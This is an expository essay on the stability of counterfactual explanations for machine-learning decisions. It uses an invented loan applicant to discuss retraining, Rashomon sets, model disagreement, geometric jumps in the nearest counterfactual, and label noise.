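# Should an explanation of a machine-learning decision stay the same when the model's accuracy changes slightly?

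## Counterfactual explanations and the question of their stability

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning decision names a change to the facts of a case that would have led the model to a different decision. For example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £12,000 on credit cards asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model turns her down, and the bank explains that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Some weeks later the bank retrains the model on newer records. In tests, the old version was correct for 90% of applicants and the new one is correct for 89.5%. The new version also turns her down, but the bank now explains that she would have got the loan with the same income if she had owed £6,000 less.

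The applicant is invented, but the first of her two explanations is a standard example in the field. Each explanation may be true of the model it came from. Researchers disagree about whether the difference between them is still a defect, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

### How a model comes to change

The bank's model is a classifier, a mathematical function that takes a description of a case and puts the case into one of a few classes, here "grant" and "refuse". The description is the input, and the items in it (income, debt, age) are its features. Nobody writes the function by hand. A learning algorithm picks it out of a large family of candidate functions by trying them on past borrowers whose outcome the bank already knows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard scheme. The training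 data are N pairs, each with the features x of one past case and its outcome y. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction, and training is the search for the candidate h with the lowest average penalty on those records:

$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The bank wants the function with the lowest average penalty over all applicants, including those who have not applied yet, but it can only estimate that average from past records. Training therefore generalizes from particular cases, and its results, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, are "never provably correct but only hypothetical". Another sample of borrowers would have produced a somewhat different function.

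Retraining a model means running the search again. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to retrain: new data have come in, someone has corrected the old data, the population has shifted over time or between regions, or the developers want different settings or a different type of model. None of these is unusual for a lender.

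Accuracy is the share of test cases, which are records the developers kept out of training, that a model classifies correctly. If accuracy falls by half a percentage point, the model makes five more errors in every thousand cases. Accuracy is an average over people, so it can hide a good deal about any one of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient cares more about how reliable a medical test is in her own case than on average. The same is true of a loan applicant and the model that assesses her.

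Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a threshold, often 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to the other. If income and debt were the only features, each possible applicant would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the boundary would be a line separating refusals from loans. Retraining the model shifts this line. The geometry is the same with twenty features, although it can no longer be drawn.

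### Counterfactual explanations and what they are for

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the counterfactual explanation its present form. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gives no binding right, because it mentions an explanation only in a non-binding recital. They also doubted that an account of a network with millions of interacting variables would help a layperson much. They proposed leaving out the inner workings and describing how the decision depends on facts outside the model, in a fixed form: the score was p because the variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if they had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant, the score would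 have been p′.

A counterfactual explanation describes the model and need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. She would not trust him if he had been born under another sign, and that is true whether or not astrology is. Similarly, the applicant's first explanation can describe the bank's model accurately even if people with incomes of £45,000 are no more likely to repay than she is.

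Wachter and colleagues name three aims that an explanation can serve for the person affected by a decision. The first is to help her understand why the decision was made. The second is to help her contest it. For example, a loan applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her low income can check the income on file and object if the bank has it wrong. The third is to show her what she could change to get the result she wants in future. Advice of this third kind is called recourse.

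Understanding or contesting a decision concerns something that one particular model has already produced, while recourse depends on a later decision that another model may make. Wachter and colleagues were aware of this and worded the third aim, recourse, to refer to the "current" model. They expected the advice to hold where a model varies little over time, or where the lender keeps it "artificially frozen" for the individual. A lender could also agree by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a certain period. Without some such arrangement, the applicant carries a risk. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) point out in *Robust to Which Model Change?* that a lender may well retrain its scoring model before she has had time to act. Mishra and colleagues describe an applicant who raises his income by 10,000, as the explanation called for, and applies again, but now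 faces a different model that may refuse him.

Any refusal has many counterfactual explanations. Our applicant would presumably also have got the loan with an income of £70,000, or with less debt, or with a little more income and a little less debt. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the facts as little as possible. They call it the "closest possible world", a term from the philosophy of counterfactual statements. A plainer name is the nearest counterfactual.

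"Nearest" requires a measure of distance, and pounds of income do not compare directly with years of age. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, and MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median amount by which people's values differ from the feature's median. If this spread is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for card debt, an extra £15,000 of income is a distance of 1.5. If the old model would also have granted the loan with £8,000 less debt, that change has a distance of 2, so the rise in income is nearer. But if debts in the bank's data varied more widely, with a spread of £8,000, the debt change would have a distance of 1 and would be nearer. The choice of measure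 can therefore change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

A computer finds the nearest counterfactual by holding the model f fixed and searching over inputs x′ for the smallest value of

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises inputs whose score misses the target, the second penalises distance from the real applicant, and the search raises the weight λ until it finds an input close enough to the desired score. For a yes-or-no decision the result has a simple geometrical meaning. It is the shortest way from the applicant's point across the decision boundary, and so it depends on where the boundary happens to run in her part of the sheet.

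Nearness is one requirement among several. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists others that researchers commonly impose: the explanation should change few features, describe a plausible person and call for achievable changes. These requirements can conflict, and which of them matters depends on the reader. A counterfactual in which the applicant is ten years younger is worthless to her as advice, but it may be the most informative one available to someone who wants to know whether the model discriminates by age. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought several diverse counterfactuals would often serve people better than the single nearest one.

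Feature attribution, a different kind of explanation, gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. The applicant might learn that her income counted heavily against her and her debt only slightly. Much of the early research on whether explanations are stable was about these scores.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model can fall short of perfect accuracy because of randomness (noise) in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty, or because of a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions that a person might find equally hard: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. The person can look up the word in a dictionary but cannot learn how the coin will land by studying coins.

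Credit data contain uncertainty from both noise and lack of knowledge. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) count clerks' mislabeling of repayment records and drift in borrowers' habits as noise. They attribute uncertainty to lack of knowledge when the records omit something relevant, such as informal income, so that the model learns an incomplete boundary.

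The line between the two is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Suppose the bank's form has no question about informal income. Of two applicants with identical forms, one may then repay and the other not, and the bank could not predict which even with thousands more of the same forms. The missing income behaves like noise until the bank adds the question, and then some of that apparent noise disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore find the word "reducible" somewhat blurry, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the split often depends on the chosen class of models. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, goes further and concludes that no exact split is possible.

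This matters to the applicant because a half-point drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show what caused it. Her explanation may have changed because the bank's new records contain more mistakes, in which case the new boundary describes the same borrowers less well. It may also have changed because borrowers have changed, in which case the new boundary may describe them better despite its slightly lower accuracy. It would be odd to judge the two cases the same way.

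### The question and its wording

The question in its present form comes from Christodoulou and Sun, who trained classifiers on increasingly noisy data and tracked how the counterfactual explanations changed. Just before their conclusions, they discuss one credit applicant whose explanation shifted as the noise increased, and ask whether such volatility after a "0.5 drop in model accuracy" is part of what makes an explanation good. Volatility here means a large change in the explanation of one case after a small change in the model's accuracy.

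They do not give a unit for the 0.5. On the scale they use for this data set, accuracy runs from 0.750 to 0.925, so a fall of 0.5 on that scale would put the model far below anything they plot. They can only mean half a percentage point. (A relative fall of half a percent would come to nearly the same thing.)

They also leave the question unanswered and do not return to it in their conclusions. Earlier in the paper, they lean toward stability, writing that if explanations change a great deal, a user cannot trust that an explanation reflects a stable underlying mechanism. But this assumes that the user wants to hear about a stable mechanism, and a user who wants to know why last month's model refused her may not care whether the mechanism is stable.

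Earlier papers raised related questions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, called robustness "a key desideratum" for explanations, meaning that similar inputs to the same model should get similar explanations. But they thought there was probably no absolute answer to how robust an explanation should be when the model itself is erratic. They suggested that a developer debugging the model may want the explanation to include the erratic parts, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs it to leave them out. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, asked whether robustness matters and thought that a single list of requirements for all explanations was "likely to be a fool's errand".

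Other writers build conflicting answers into their definitions of a trustworthy explanation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes it as an axiom that a reliable explanation evolves smoothly under small changes, including model updates. By that standard, if the update was small, the applicant's two explanations count against the method that produced them. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) requires different explanation methods to agree about the same model, and distinct models to get distinct explanations. By that standard, the bank's two models should have different explanations, and it would be suspicious if they had the same one. Mishra and colleagues had already observed that researchers who call for robust explanations do not agree on what "robust" means.

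Whether the applicant's two explanations reveal a fault likewise depends on what should stay stable, under what change to the model, and why she wanted an explanation. She could reasonably ask for the same explanation next month, or only for an assurance that £45,000 will still be enough. The bank may have retrained the model on a new sample of similar borrowers, or on borrowers who now behave differently. She may be checking her file for a mistake, or planning how much to earn and repay over the coming year.

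## What "stable" and "a small change in accuracy" can mean

The bank's explanation depends on the applicant's details, the model, the method that searches for an explanation, and any random numbers the method uses. Each of these can change while the others stay fixed, so there are four kinds of stability. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) gives the same four as the causes of unstable counterfactuals.

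Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used "robustness" to mean stability under small changes of the input, so that similar applicants get similar explanations. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) describe two financially similar people whom a lender refuses. To be accepted, one needs a slightly higher monthly income, while the other needs a much higher one and other improvements. They regard this as unfair because a system should treat similar people similarly. To measure instability, they add small random errors to one person's details and average the distance between her original counterfactual and those for the altered versions. For a model with a straight decision boundary, if each of d features gets an independent error of variance 1, the squared distance averages exactly d − 1. Artelt and colleagues conclude that instability grows with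 the number of features. But the average squared distance between the original and altered inputs is d, so the explanation moves slightly less than the input does.

The result can also depend on the explanation method's settings, such as the measure of distance, the weight λ or the rule for when to stop searching. Many methods start from a random point. If several counterfactuals are about equally near, a different random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices) can lead the search to a different one, so an applicant who asks twice could get two different explanations from the same model. Training a neural network also uses random numbers, but a new seed there produces a new model, so it counts as a change of model.

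Researchers use conflicting terms for these properties. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) uses "robustness" when the model is fixed and "stability" when it changes, whereas *CONFEX* (2025) uses "stability" only for small changes to the counterfactual itself. Such changes matter when someone follows advice inexactly. In the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024), an applicant who is told to earn £55,000 reaches £55,100 and might still be refused. Of the 35 methods in that survey, 18 aim at robustness against model changes.

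The bank gave its second explanation after retraining the model, but the retraining may not have caused the difference. If the bank also changed the random seed, which sets where the search starts, the old model might have yielded the second explanation too. For a fair comparison, the bank would change the model and keep the applicant, the settings and the seed the same.

### Sameness and continued validity

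If only the model changes, stability can mean sameness, where the old and new models yield the same or nearly the same explanation. It can also mean continued validity, where the old counterfactual still gets the desired outcome from the new model. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction and criticize most work on robustness for ensuring only consistent predictions.

An explanation can remain valid without staying the same. Suppose £6,000 less debt would be enough under the new model. With the spreads assumed earlier (£10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt), that change has a distance of 1.5, the same as £15,000 more income. If an income of £45,000 is also still enough, the two counterfactuals tie and the search may return either. The applicant's explanation can therefore switch from income to debt even though the advice she already had still works.

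If "the same" allows for small differences, an explanation can also stay the same without remaining valid. Suppose the new model requires an income of £45,500. Most people would call that nearly the same explanation, but an applicant who has worked her way up to £45,000 gets a second refusal. To rule this out, the two explanations must be exactly the same, and the new one must be true of the new model. If the new model instead grants her the loan without her having to earn more, there is no second refusal to explain and so no new explanation to compare with the old one, though the old advice may still be valid.

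Wang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting sameness. People with the same details should not receive advice that is harder for some to follow than for others, and a person who has made an effort to follow one explanation may find that effort wasted when the next one is different. Only the first reason concerns sameness. The second supports continued validity, because the effort is wasted only if the old advice has stopped working. Wang and colleagues also do not want sameness everywhere. For example, someone studying how climate change affects sea turtles may want explanations that respond to small changes in temperature.

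The usual measure of continued validity is the invalidation rate, the probability that a counterfactual fails under a model drawn from a stated set. For a counterfactual x′ that the old model accepts, it is

$$IV(x', Q) = \Pr_{f' \sim Q}\big[\,f' \text{ refuses } x'\,\big]$$

where Q says which new models may turn up and how likely each one is. If the bank trains 25 possible replacements, all equally likely, and five of them refuse an applicant with an income of £45,000, the invalidation rate is 20%. Nobody has to run the explanation method again to find this out, so its settings and seed cannot confuse the result.

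The rate means little unless Q is specified. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate for neural networks and considers networks that differ in their random starting weights or in a single training record. Kostrzewa and Zięba compare eight kinds of change. For one method on breast-cancer data, they found that about 6% of the counterfactuals failed after a slight change to the model's parameters, and 89% failed after the model was retrained from a new random start.

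### Why accuracy is not a distance between models

Asking for stability under a small change in the model requires a way to measure the change. One way is to compare parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but this can mislead. On the breast-cancer data, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that small updates changed no parameter by more than about 0.008, while the largest parameter difference between models trained from separate random starts was 0.62 to 0.71. Yet such models can still make similar predictions. If two models have different architectures, their parameters do not correspond at all.

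Disagreement, the share of cases on which two models give different outputs, avoids this difficulty. The question about the half-point fall uses accuracy instead of either measure. Accuracy compares each model's outputs with the correct answers, not with the other model's outputs.

The bank's two models show how much this leaves open. Out of 1,000 test applicants, the old model is wrong about 100 and the new one about 105. With only two possible outputs, the models disagree about an applicant exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If they share s errors, the number of disagreements is therefore

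$$(100 - s) + (105 - s) = 205 - 2s$$

If the new model repeats all 100 of the old errors and adds five, the models disagree on five applicants, or 0.5%. If they share no errors, they disagree on 205, or 20.5%. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives these smallest and largest possible disagreements as the difference and the sum of the two error rates. If the errors were independent, about ten or eleven would coincide and the models would disagree on 18.4% of applicants. Errors usually overlap much more than that, and Kostrzewa and Zięba measured an average disagreement of 4.9% after retraining on resampled data. But the two accuracy figures alone show only that disagreement is between 0.5% and 20.5%.

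Models with equal accuracy can also reach the upper limit on disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) constructs a case with two yes-or-no features and 100 people, 25 for each combination of answers. The correct output is "yes" if exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier (one with a straight boundary) can get at most three of the four groups right. Four classifiers achieve this, each wrong about a different group, so each has an accuracy of 75% and any two of them disagree on half the people. The difference in accuracy between these models is zero, so it isn't a true distance, which is zero only between a thing and itself.

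Marx and colleagues then turned to real data, the COMPAS records, which researchers use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They searched for the linear classifier that disagreed most with the best one while staying within a given margin of its accuracy. A classifier only 1% less accurate gave a different prediction for over 17% of the people. This is a worst case, and ordinary retraining may change far fewer predictions.

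There are conditions under which good performance does force models to agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* considers models with numerical outputs and a strongly convex loss, which is a penalty that curves upwards at least at some minimum rate μ; squared error is an example. If two such models differ, the average of their outputs has a lower loss than the mean of their two losses, and the saving grows with the gap between them. So if no available model could do much better than these two, the gap must be small. In symbols, *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives the bound

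$$D(f_1, f_2) \le \frac{4}{\mu}\big(R(f_1) - R(f^*)\big) + \frac{4}{\mu}\big(R(f_2) - R(f^*)\big)$$

where D is the average squared gap between the outputs, R is the expected loss and f* is the best model. The argument doesn't carry over to accuracy, because a count of right and wrong answers has no such curvature. The average of two of the classifiers in the example with 100 people need not be any more accurate than either of them.

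Accuracy can also fall when the model has not changed at all. Suppose a model has accuracy a, and someone flips a randomly chosen share r of the test labels, so that "repaid" becomes "defaulted" and the reverse. The model still scores a point where it was right and the label survived, and it gains one where it was wrong and the label flipped. Its measured accuracy is then, on average,

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r$$

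With a = 0.9 and r = 0.05, measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. This is four points lower than before, but the model's decisions are all unchanged, and so are the explanations if the explanation method and seed are fixed. Flipping about six labels in a thousand lowers measured accuracy by half a point. Even when every label is correct, chance alone can shift measured accuracy by a similar amount. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy on 1,000 test cases is nearly one percentage point.

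Low disagreement would be better evidence that little has changed, but it doesn't guarantee stable explanations either. The nearest counterfactual is usually a person who is not in the test set, and two models can agree on every test case but have different decision boundaries between those cases. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with two models that make identical predictions on the data but have conflicting explanations of which of two features matters more. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), Gemou, Gamba and colleagues replaced only the final classifying part of their models, which changed the counterfactual outcomes but left accuracy largely unchanged.

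### The requirement, stated exactly

If accuracy does not measure how far apart two models are, one may wonder why a margin of accuracy should come into the requirement at all. The best answer is that it marks out the models the bank could equally well have chosen. The Rashomon set consists of all models, within a chosen class, whose performance is within a small margin ε of the best. In terms of accuracy, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) write it in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, it is

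$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{Acc}(f) \ge \mathrm{Acc}^* - \varepsilon \,\}$$

where 𝓕 is the chosen class and Acc* is the highest accuracy in it. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting testimony about the same event. Some authors measure the margin from a satisfactory reference model instead of from the best one, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) does, adding that the right margin depends on the application. Marx and colleagues suggest making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. By that standard half a point is a modest margin for a lender with 1,000 test cases. If the bank's old model is the best in its class, a margin of half a point puts both of its models in the set.

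Nobody can list every version of a neural network whose accuracy falls within the margin. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 copies of each network with different random seeds and kept those within the margin. The size of the set they kept was a poor guide to how much the networks in it disagreed, because varying the starting weights often gave smaller sets with more disagreement.

The stability requirement can now take a precise form. Write g(f, x) for the explanation that a fixed method gives for applicant x under model f, and d for a distance between explanations. The strict form says that for every model f′ in the Rashomon set that also refuses x,

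$$d\big(g(f, x),\, g(f', x)\big) \le \tau$$

where τ is the largest difference that still counts as the same explanation, and is zero if the explanations must be identical. The probabilistic form asks for this only with high probability:

$$\Pr_{f' \sim Q}\Big[\, d\big(g(f, x),\, g(f', x)\big) \le \tau \,\Big] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here Q covers the models that refuse x and that the bank's retraining might plausibly produce within the margin. The risk the bank accepts that the explanation will change is α. Both forms concern whether the explanation stays the same. For continued validity, the condition inside them becomes "f′ grants the loan to x′", and the restriction to models that refuse x can be dropped.

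The strict form is hard to satisfy. The bank's old model could be altered only in a tiny region around the recommended point, so that it refuses someone with our applicant's debts and an income of £45,000. If no test case lies in that region, the altered model has the same accuracy and, in a flexible enough class, belongs to the Rashomon set. The old counterfactual fails under the altered model, so the explanation may have to change too. The same kind of change can be made around any other counterfactual that lies away from the test cases.

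The requirement also extends to models with very different accuracies if it applies to any two models half a percentage point apart and the explanations must be identical. Models at 90% and 89.5% must then share an explanation, as must models at 89.5% and 89%, and so on down to a model that does no better than chance. A method could comply by giving the applicant the same explanation for every model, but the bank could produce that explanation without a model.

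The trick doesn't work against the probabilistic form, because ordinary retraining is very unlikely to produce the contrived model. A bank can also test this form, at least for whether a counterfactual stays valid. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, train a sample of possible replacements and count how many leave the counterfactual valid. With 32 replacements, a required probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 95%, the settings Kostrzewa and Zięba use for this method, the counterfactual passes only if it stays valid under all 32. The result depends much more on how the bank retrains, which determines Q, than on the margin of accuracy.

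The most promising reason to want the strict form is fairness. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) says that users should not suffer because of which of several similarly accurate models an organisation happens to deploy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adds that a person refused by one model may have grounds for complaint if an equally accurate one would have approved her. These complaints are serious, but they are mainly about the decision rather than the explanation. If the bank's choice among equally good models decided her case, an explanation that stayed the same across all of them would hide this from her. Marx and colleagues argue for telling people about competing models, partly because it would discourage unwarranted justifications of the model in use.

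A defender of the strict form may reply that accuracy is often the only figure users and managers see. A manager or customer who learns that accuracy has slipped from 90% to 89.5% will assume the model is much the same. If the explanations then change completely, they may reasonably feel misled, even if the mathematics of disagreement allows such a change.

People are surprised in this way because they were shown the wrong figure. Marx and colleagues want developers to report how many predictions depend on the choice of model, just as they report test error. Disagreement between the old and new models is even easier to measure. As Klabunde and colleagues note, it requires only the two models' outputs, not the correct answers, so the bank could compute it on this month's applicants without waiting years to learn who repaid.

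## Why the nearest counterfactual can jump

After retraining, a model may still refuse the same applicant, but the explanation can switch from income to debt. The main reason is geometric and can be shown with a two-feature model.

### Two routes to approval

A simpler model than the bank's might grant a loan to anyone with a high enough income or a low enough debt. We write x₁ for how far a person's income is above £30,000 and x₂ for how far their debt is below £12,000, in units of the typical spreads assumed earlier (£10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt). Our applicant is at (0, 0). The model approves anyone with x₁ of at least 2 (an income of at least £50,000) or x₂ of at least 2.1 (a debt of at most £3,600). Her nearest counterfactual is (2, 0), at a distance of 2.0, because the nearest point that qualifies on debt, (0, 2.1), is 2.1 away.

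Retraining then moves the income threshold from 2 to 2.15, or £51,500. Reducing debt is now the shorter route to approval, so the applicant's nearest counterfactual is (0, 2.1). The model has changed its decision only for people who earn between £50,000 and £51,500 and owe more than £3,600. Her distance to approval has risen from 2.0 to 2.1, but her explanation has switched from earning £20,000 more to owing £8,400 less. The two counterfactuals are 2.9 apart in a straight line.

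The distance to approval cannot jump in this way. Call the set of approved inputs A before retraining and A′ after it. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets, d_H, is the furthest that anyone in either set would have to travel to reach the other. Here it is 0.15, since someone who only just qualified by income now needs that much more. Any applicant can reach A′ by going to the nearest point of A and then travelling at most d_H further, and the same holds with the sets exchanged. Therefore

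$$|\,d(x, A) - d(x, A')\,| \le d_H(A, A')$$

for every applicant x. The nearest point itself obeys no such rule. All that holds in general is that the old and new nearest points cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from the applicant, which is 4.1 here and so rules out very little.

The nearest counterfactual can jump when the two routes are almost equally long. Under the old model they are equally long for people with x₂ = x₁ + 0.1, and under the new model for people with x₂ = x₁ − 0.05. Everyone between those two lines switches from income to debt. If refused applicants were spread evenly over the rectangle from (0, 0) to (2, 2.1), about 7% of them would switch. Many more, the 52% for whom the income route was shorter, would find that their old advice no longer works, because it falls short of the new threshold. Most of these people would get a new explanation that looks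 almost the same as the old one, with £51,500 in place of £50,000.

Mathematicians call the set of points with more than one nearest point the medial axis. In *Size of the medial axis and stability of Federer's curvature measures*, Mérigot (2010) explains that when a set changes slightly, one expects the nearest point to move far only for points close to a medial axis. The medial axis of a typical set is dense, so there is a tie arbitrarily close to every applicant. Many of these ties are harmless because the tied points lie close together, and Mérigot shows that ties between well-separated points take up only a limited region. He also proves that the nearest point, averaged over all positions in a bounded region, changes continuously with the set. For a small Hausdorff distance δ between the original and changed sets, the average change is at most proportional to δ^h, for any exponent h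 below 1/(4d − 2), where d is the number of features. With two features, the exponent is just under 1/6. With twenty, it is under 1/78, so halving the change in the model lowers the guaranteed limit by less than 1%. This limit describes the worst case. The two-route model behaves much better, since the share of people who switch shrinks in proportion to the movement of the threshold.

The explanation method is working correctly here. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, drew a similar picture of neighbouring cases with very different counterfactuals, each close to a different stretch of the boundary. They concluded that such variation may simply be information about the boundary.

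Even a straight boundary can produce a jump if the distance measure adds up the changes feature by feature, as the one from Wachter and colleagues does. The nearest counterfactual then changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit of spread. Suppose an applicant is 1 short of the required score, each unit of extra income adds 0.50, and each unit of debt repaid adds 0.49. Reaching the required score takes 2.00 units of income or 2.04 units of debt repayment, so the bank recommends raising income. If retraining lowers the weight on income to 0.48, the applicant would need 2.08 units of income, and the recommendation switches to repaying debt. With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual would change both features together, and retraining would move it only from 1.02 units of income and 1.00 of debt repayment to 1.02 and 1.04.

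### An impossibility theorem

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no explanation method can avoid these jumps if its explanations must also show people how to get a better outcome. Their theorem is about feature attributions, but it also covers counterfactual explanations, because subtracting the applicant's data from a counterfactual gives one number per feature, as an attribution does.

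The theorem concerns two properties of attribution methods. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever the user could get a good enough outcome by changing her data by at most a fixed distance δ, the attribution points in the direction of such a change. A method is robust if it is continuous, so that a small enough change in her data never makes the attribution jump. The theorem states that for any measure of what the user wants that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. This excludes trivial cases where the user can never be satisfied or always is already.

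Fokkema and colleagues sketch the proof with a single feature x and a score of x². Suppose a person wants to raise her score by at least 1 and can move at most 2. Someone at x = 1 has to move right, since moving 2 to the left takes her to −1, where the score is the same as before. Someone at −1 has to move left. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. The attribution must therefore be negative to the left of this middle stretch and positive to the right of it, so a continuous attribution would have to be zero somewhere inside. At that point it would recommend no direction, even though moving either way would work. Fokkema and colleagues expect this problem in most models people use in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature.

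In one example from the literature, a model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1. The nearest counterfactual for someone just east of the centre is on the circle's eastern edge, but for someone just west of the centre it is on the western edge, so a small change in position can make it jump across the circle. At the exact centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and choosing any one of them still leaves the explanation discontinuous.

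This difficulty does not arise if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved points stays inside the region. Each applicant then has exactly one nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, and it changes continuously with her data. The two-route region is not convex, but it would be if the model required both a high income and a low debt. The same retraining would then move our applicant's nearest counterfactual only from (2, 2.1) to (2.15, 2.1). However, Fokkema and colleagues say that only very simple classifiers meet a condition of this kind.

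The theorem is about changes of input, but it has a consequence for one kind of model change. If retraining slides the whole boundary slightly to the left without altering its shape, the effect on an applicant is the same as if the boundary had stayed still and she had moved to the right. So if every method that offers recourse must jump somewhere as people move past a fixed model, it must also jump for a fixed person at some position of the sliding model. Real retraining also bends the boundary, so changing the model can have quite different effects from changing the input. For example, under the feature-by-feature measure of distance, a linear model with unequal weights recommends changing the same feature for everybody, so changing the input never switches the feature, but retraining can. The theorem also does not show how many applicants are near a jump.

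### Flat scores and noisy labels

How far the boundary moves depends on how steeply the score rises near it. A linear model computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and approves an applicant if the score is at least 0. The straight-line distance from x to the boundary is

$$\frac{|\,w \cdot x + b\,|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If retraining changes b by Δ, the boundary moves by Δ/‖w‖. With one feature, a weight of 1 and b = −2, the boundary is at 2, and lowering b by 0.1 moves it to 2.1. With a weight of 0.2 and b = −0.4 the boundary is also at 2, but lowering b by 0.1 moves it to 2.5.

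Errors in the training records make the score flatter. Let p be the true probability that an applicant with certain features repays, and suppose clerks record the wrong outcome in a randomly chosen share r of cases. The records then show repayment with probability

$$(1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = (1-2r)\,p + r$$

a formula that van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, take as the starting point of their analysis. If p is 0.5, the result is also 0.5, whatever the value of r. A lender that approves everyone with at least an even chance of repaying should therefore draw the same boundary from the faulty records as from correct ones. In *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), Cannings, Fan and Samworth confirm that the best possible classifier stays the same as long as r is below one half.

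The slope, however, is multiplied by 1 − 2r. Suppose the probability of repayment rises by 2 percentage points for each extra £1,000 of income near the boundary. If the model's estimate is off by 1 point, the boundary is £500 from where it should be. If clerks get a fifth of the records wrong (r = 0.2), the slope falls to 1.2 points per £1,000, and the same error moves the boundary by £833. Each retraining brings a new estimation error, so noisy records make the boundary move more from one version to the next. Cannings and colleagues find the same factor in their bound on a trained classifier's error rate. The classifier's excess over the best achievable error rate is at most 1/(1 − 2r) times the corresponding excess on the noisy records.

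A small amount of new label noise has little effect through this mechanism. As worked out earlier, mislabelling about six records in a thousand (r = 0.006) lowers measured accuracy by half a point. That much noise makes the boundary wander only a little over 1% more. Noise that was already in the data can matter much more. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are wrong. If those errors were random, the boundary would wander between 1.2 and 4.3 times as much as with clean labels. A lender with data like that should expect volatile explanations even when accuracy has not fallen.

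The boundary stays in place only under favourable conditions. Suppose clerks record a fifth of repaid loans as defaults but never record a default as repaid. If the true probability of repayment is p, the recorded probability is 0.8p, which reaches 0.5 only when p is 0.625. A model trained on these records would refuse everyone whose true chance of repaying is between 50% and 62.5%. The type of model also matters. Cannings and colleagues show that linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a bell curve to each class, usually ends up with the wrong boundary even when the noise is symmetric, unless the two classes are equally common. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a result that, on some data sets that a straight line separates perfectly, any amount of symmetric noise leaves linear models trained with the usual convex penalties, including logistic regression, no better than guessing.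 These data sets are specially constructed, and van Rooyen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible class of models, or strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights), avoids the problem.

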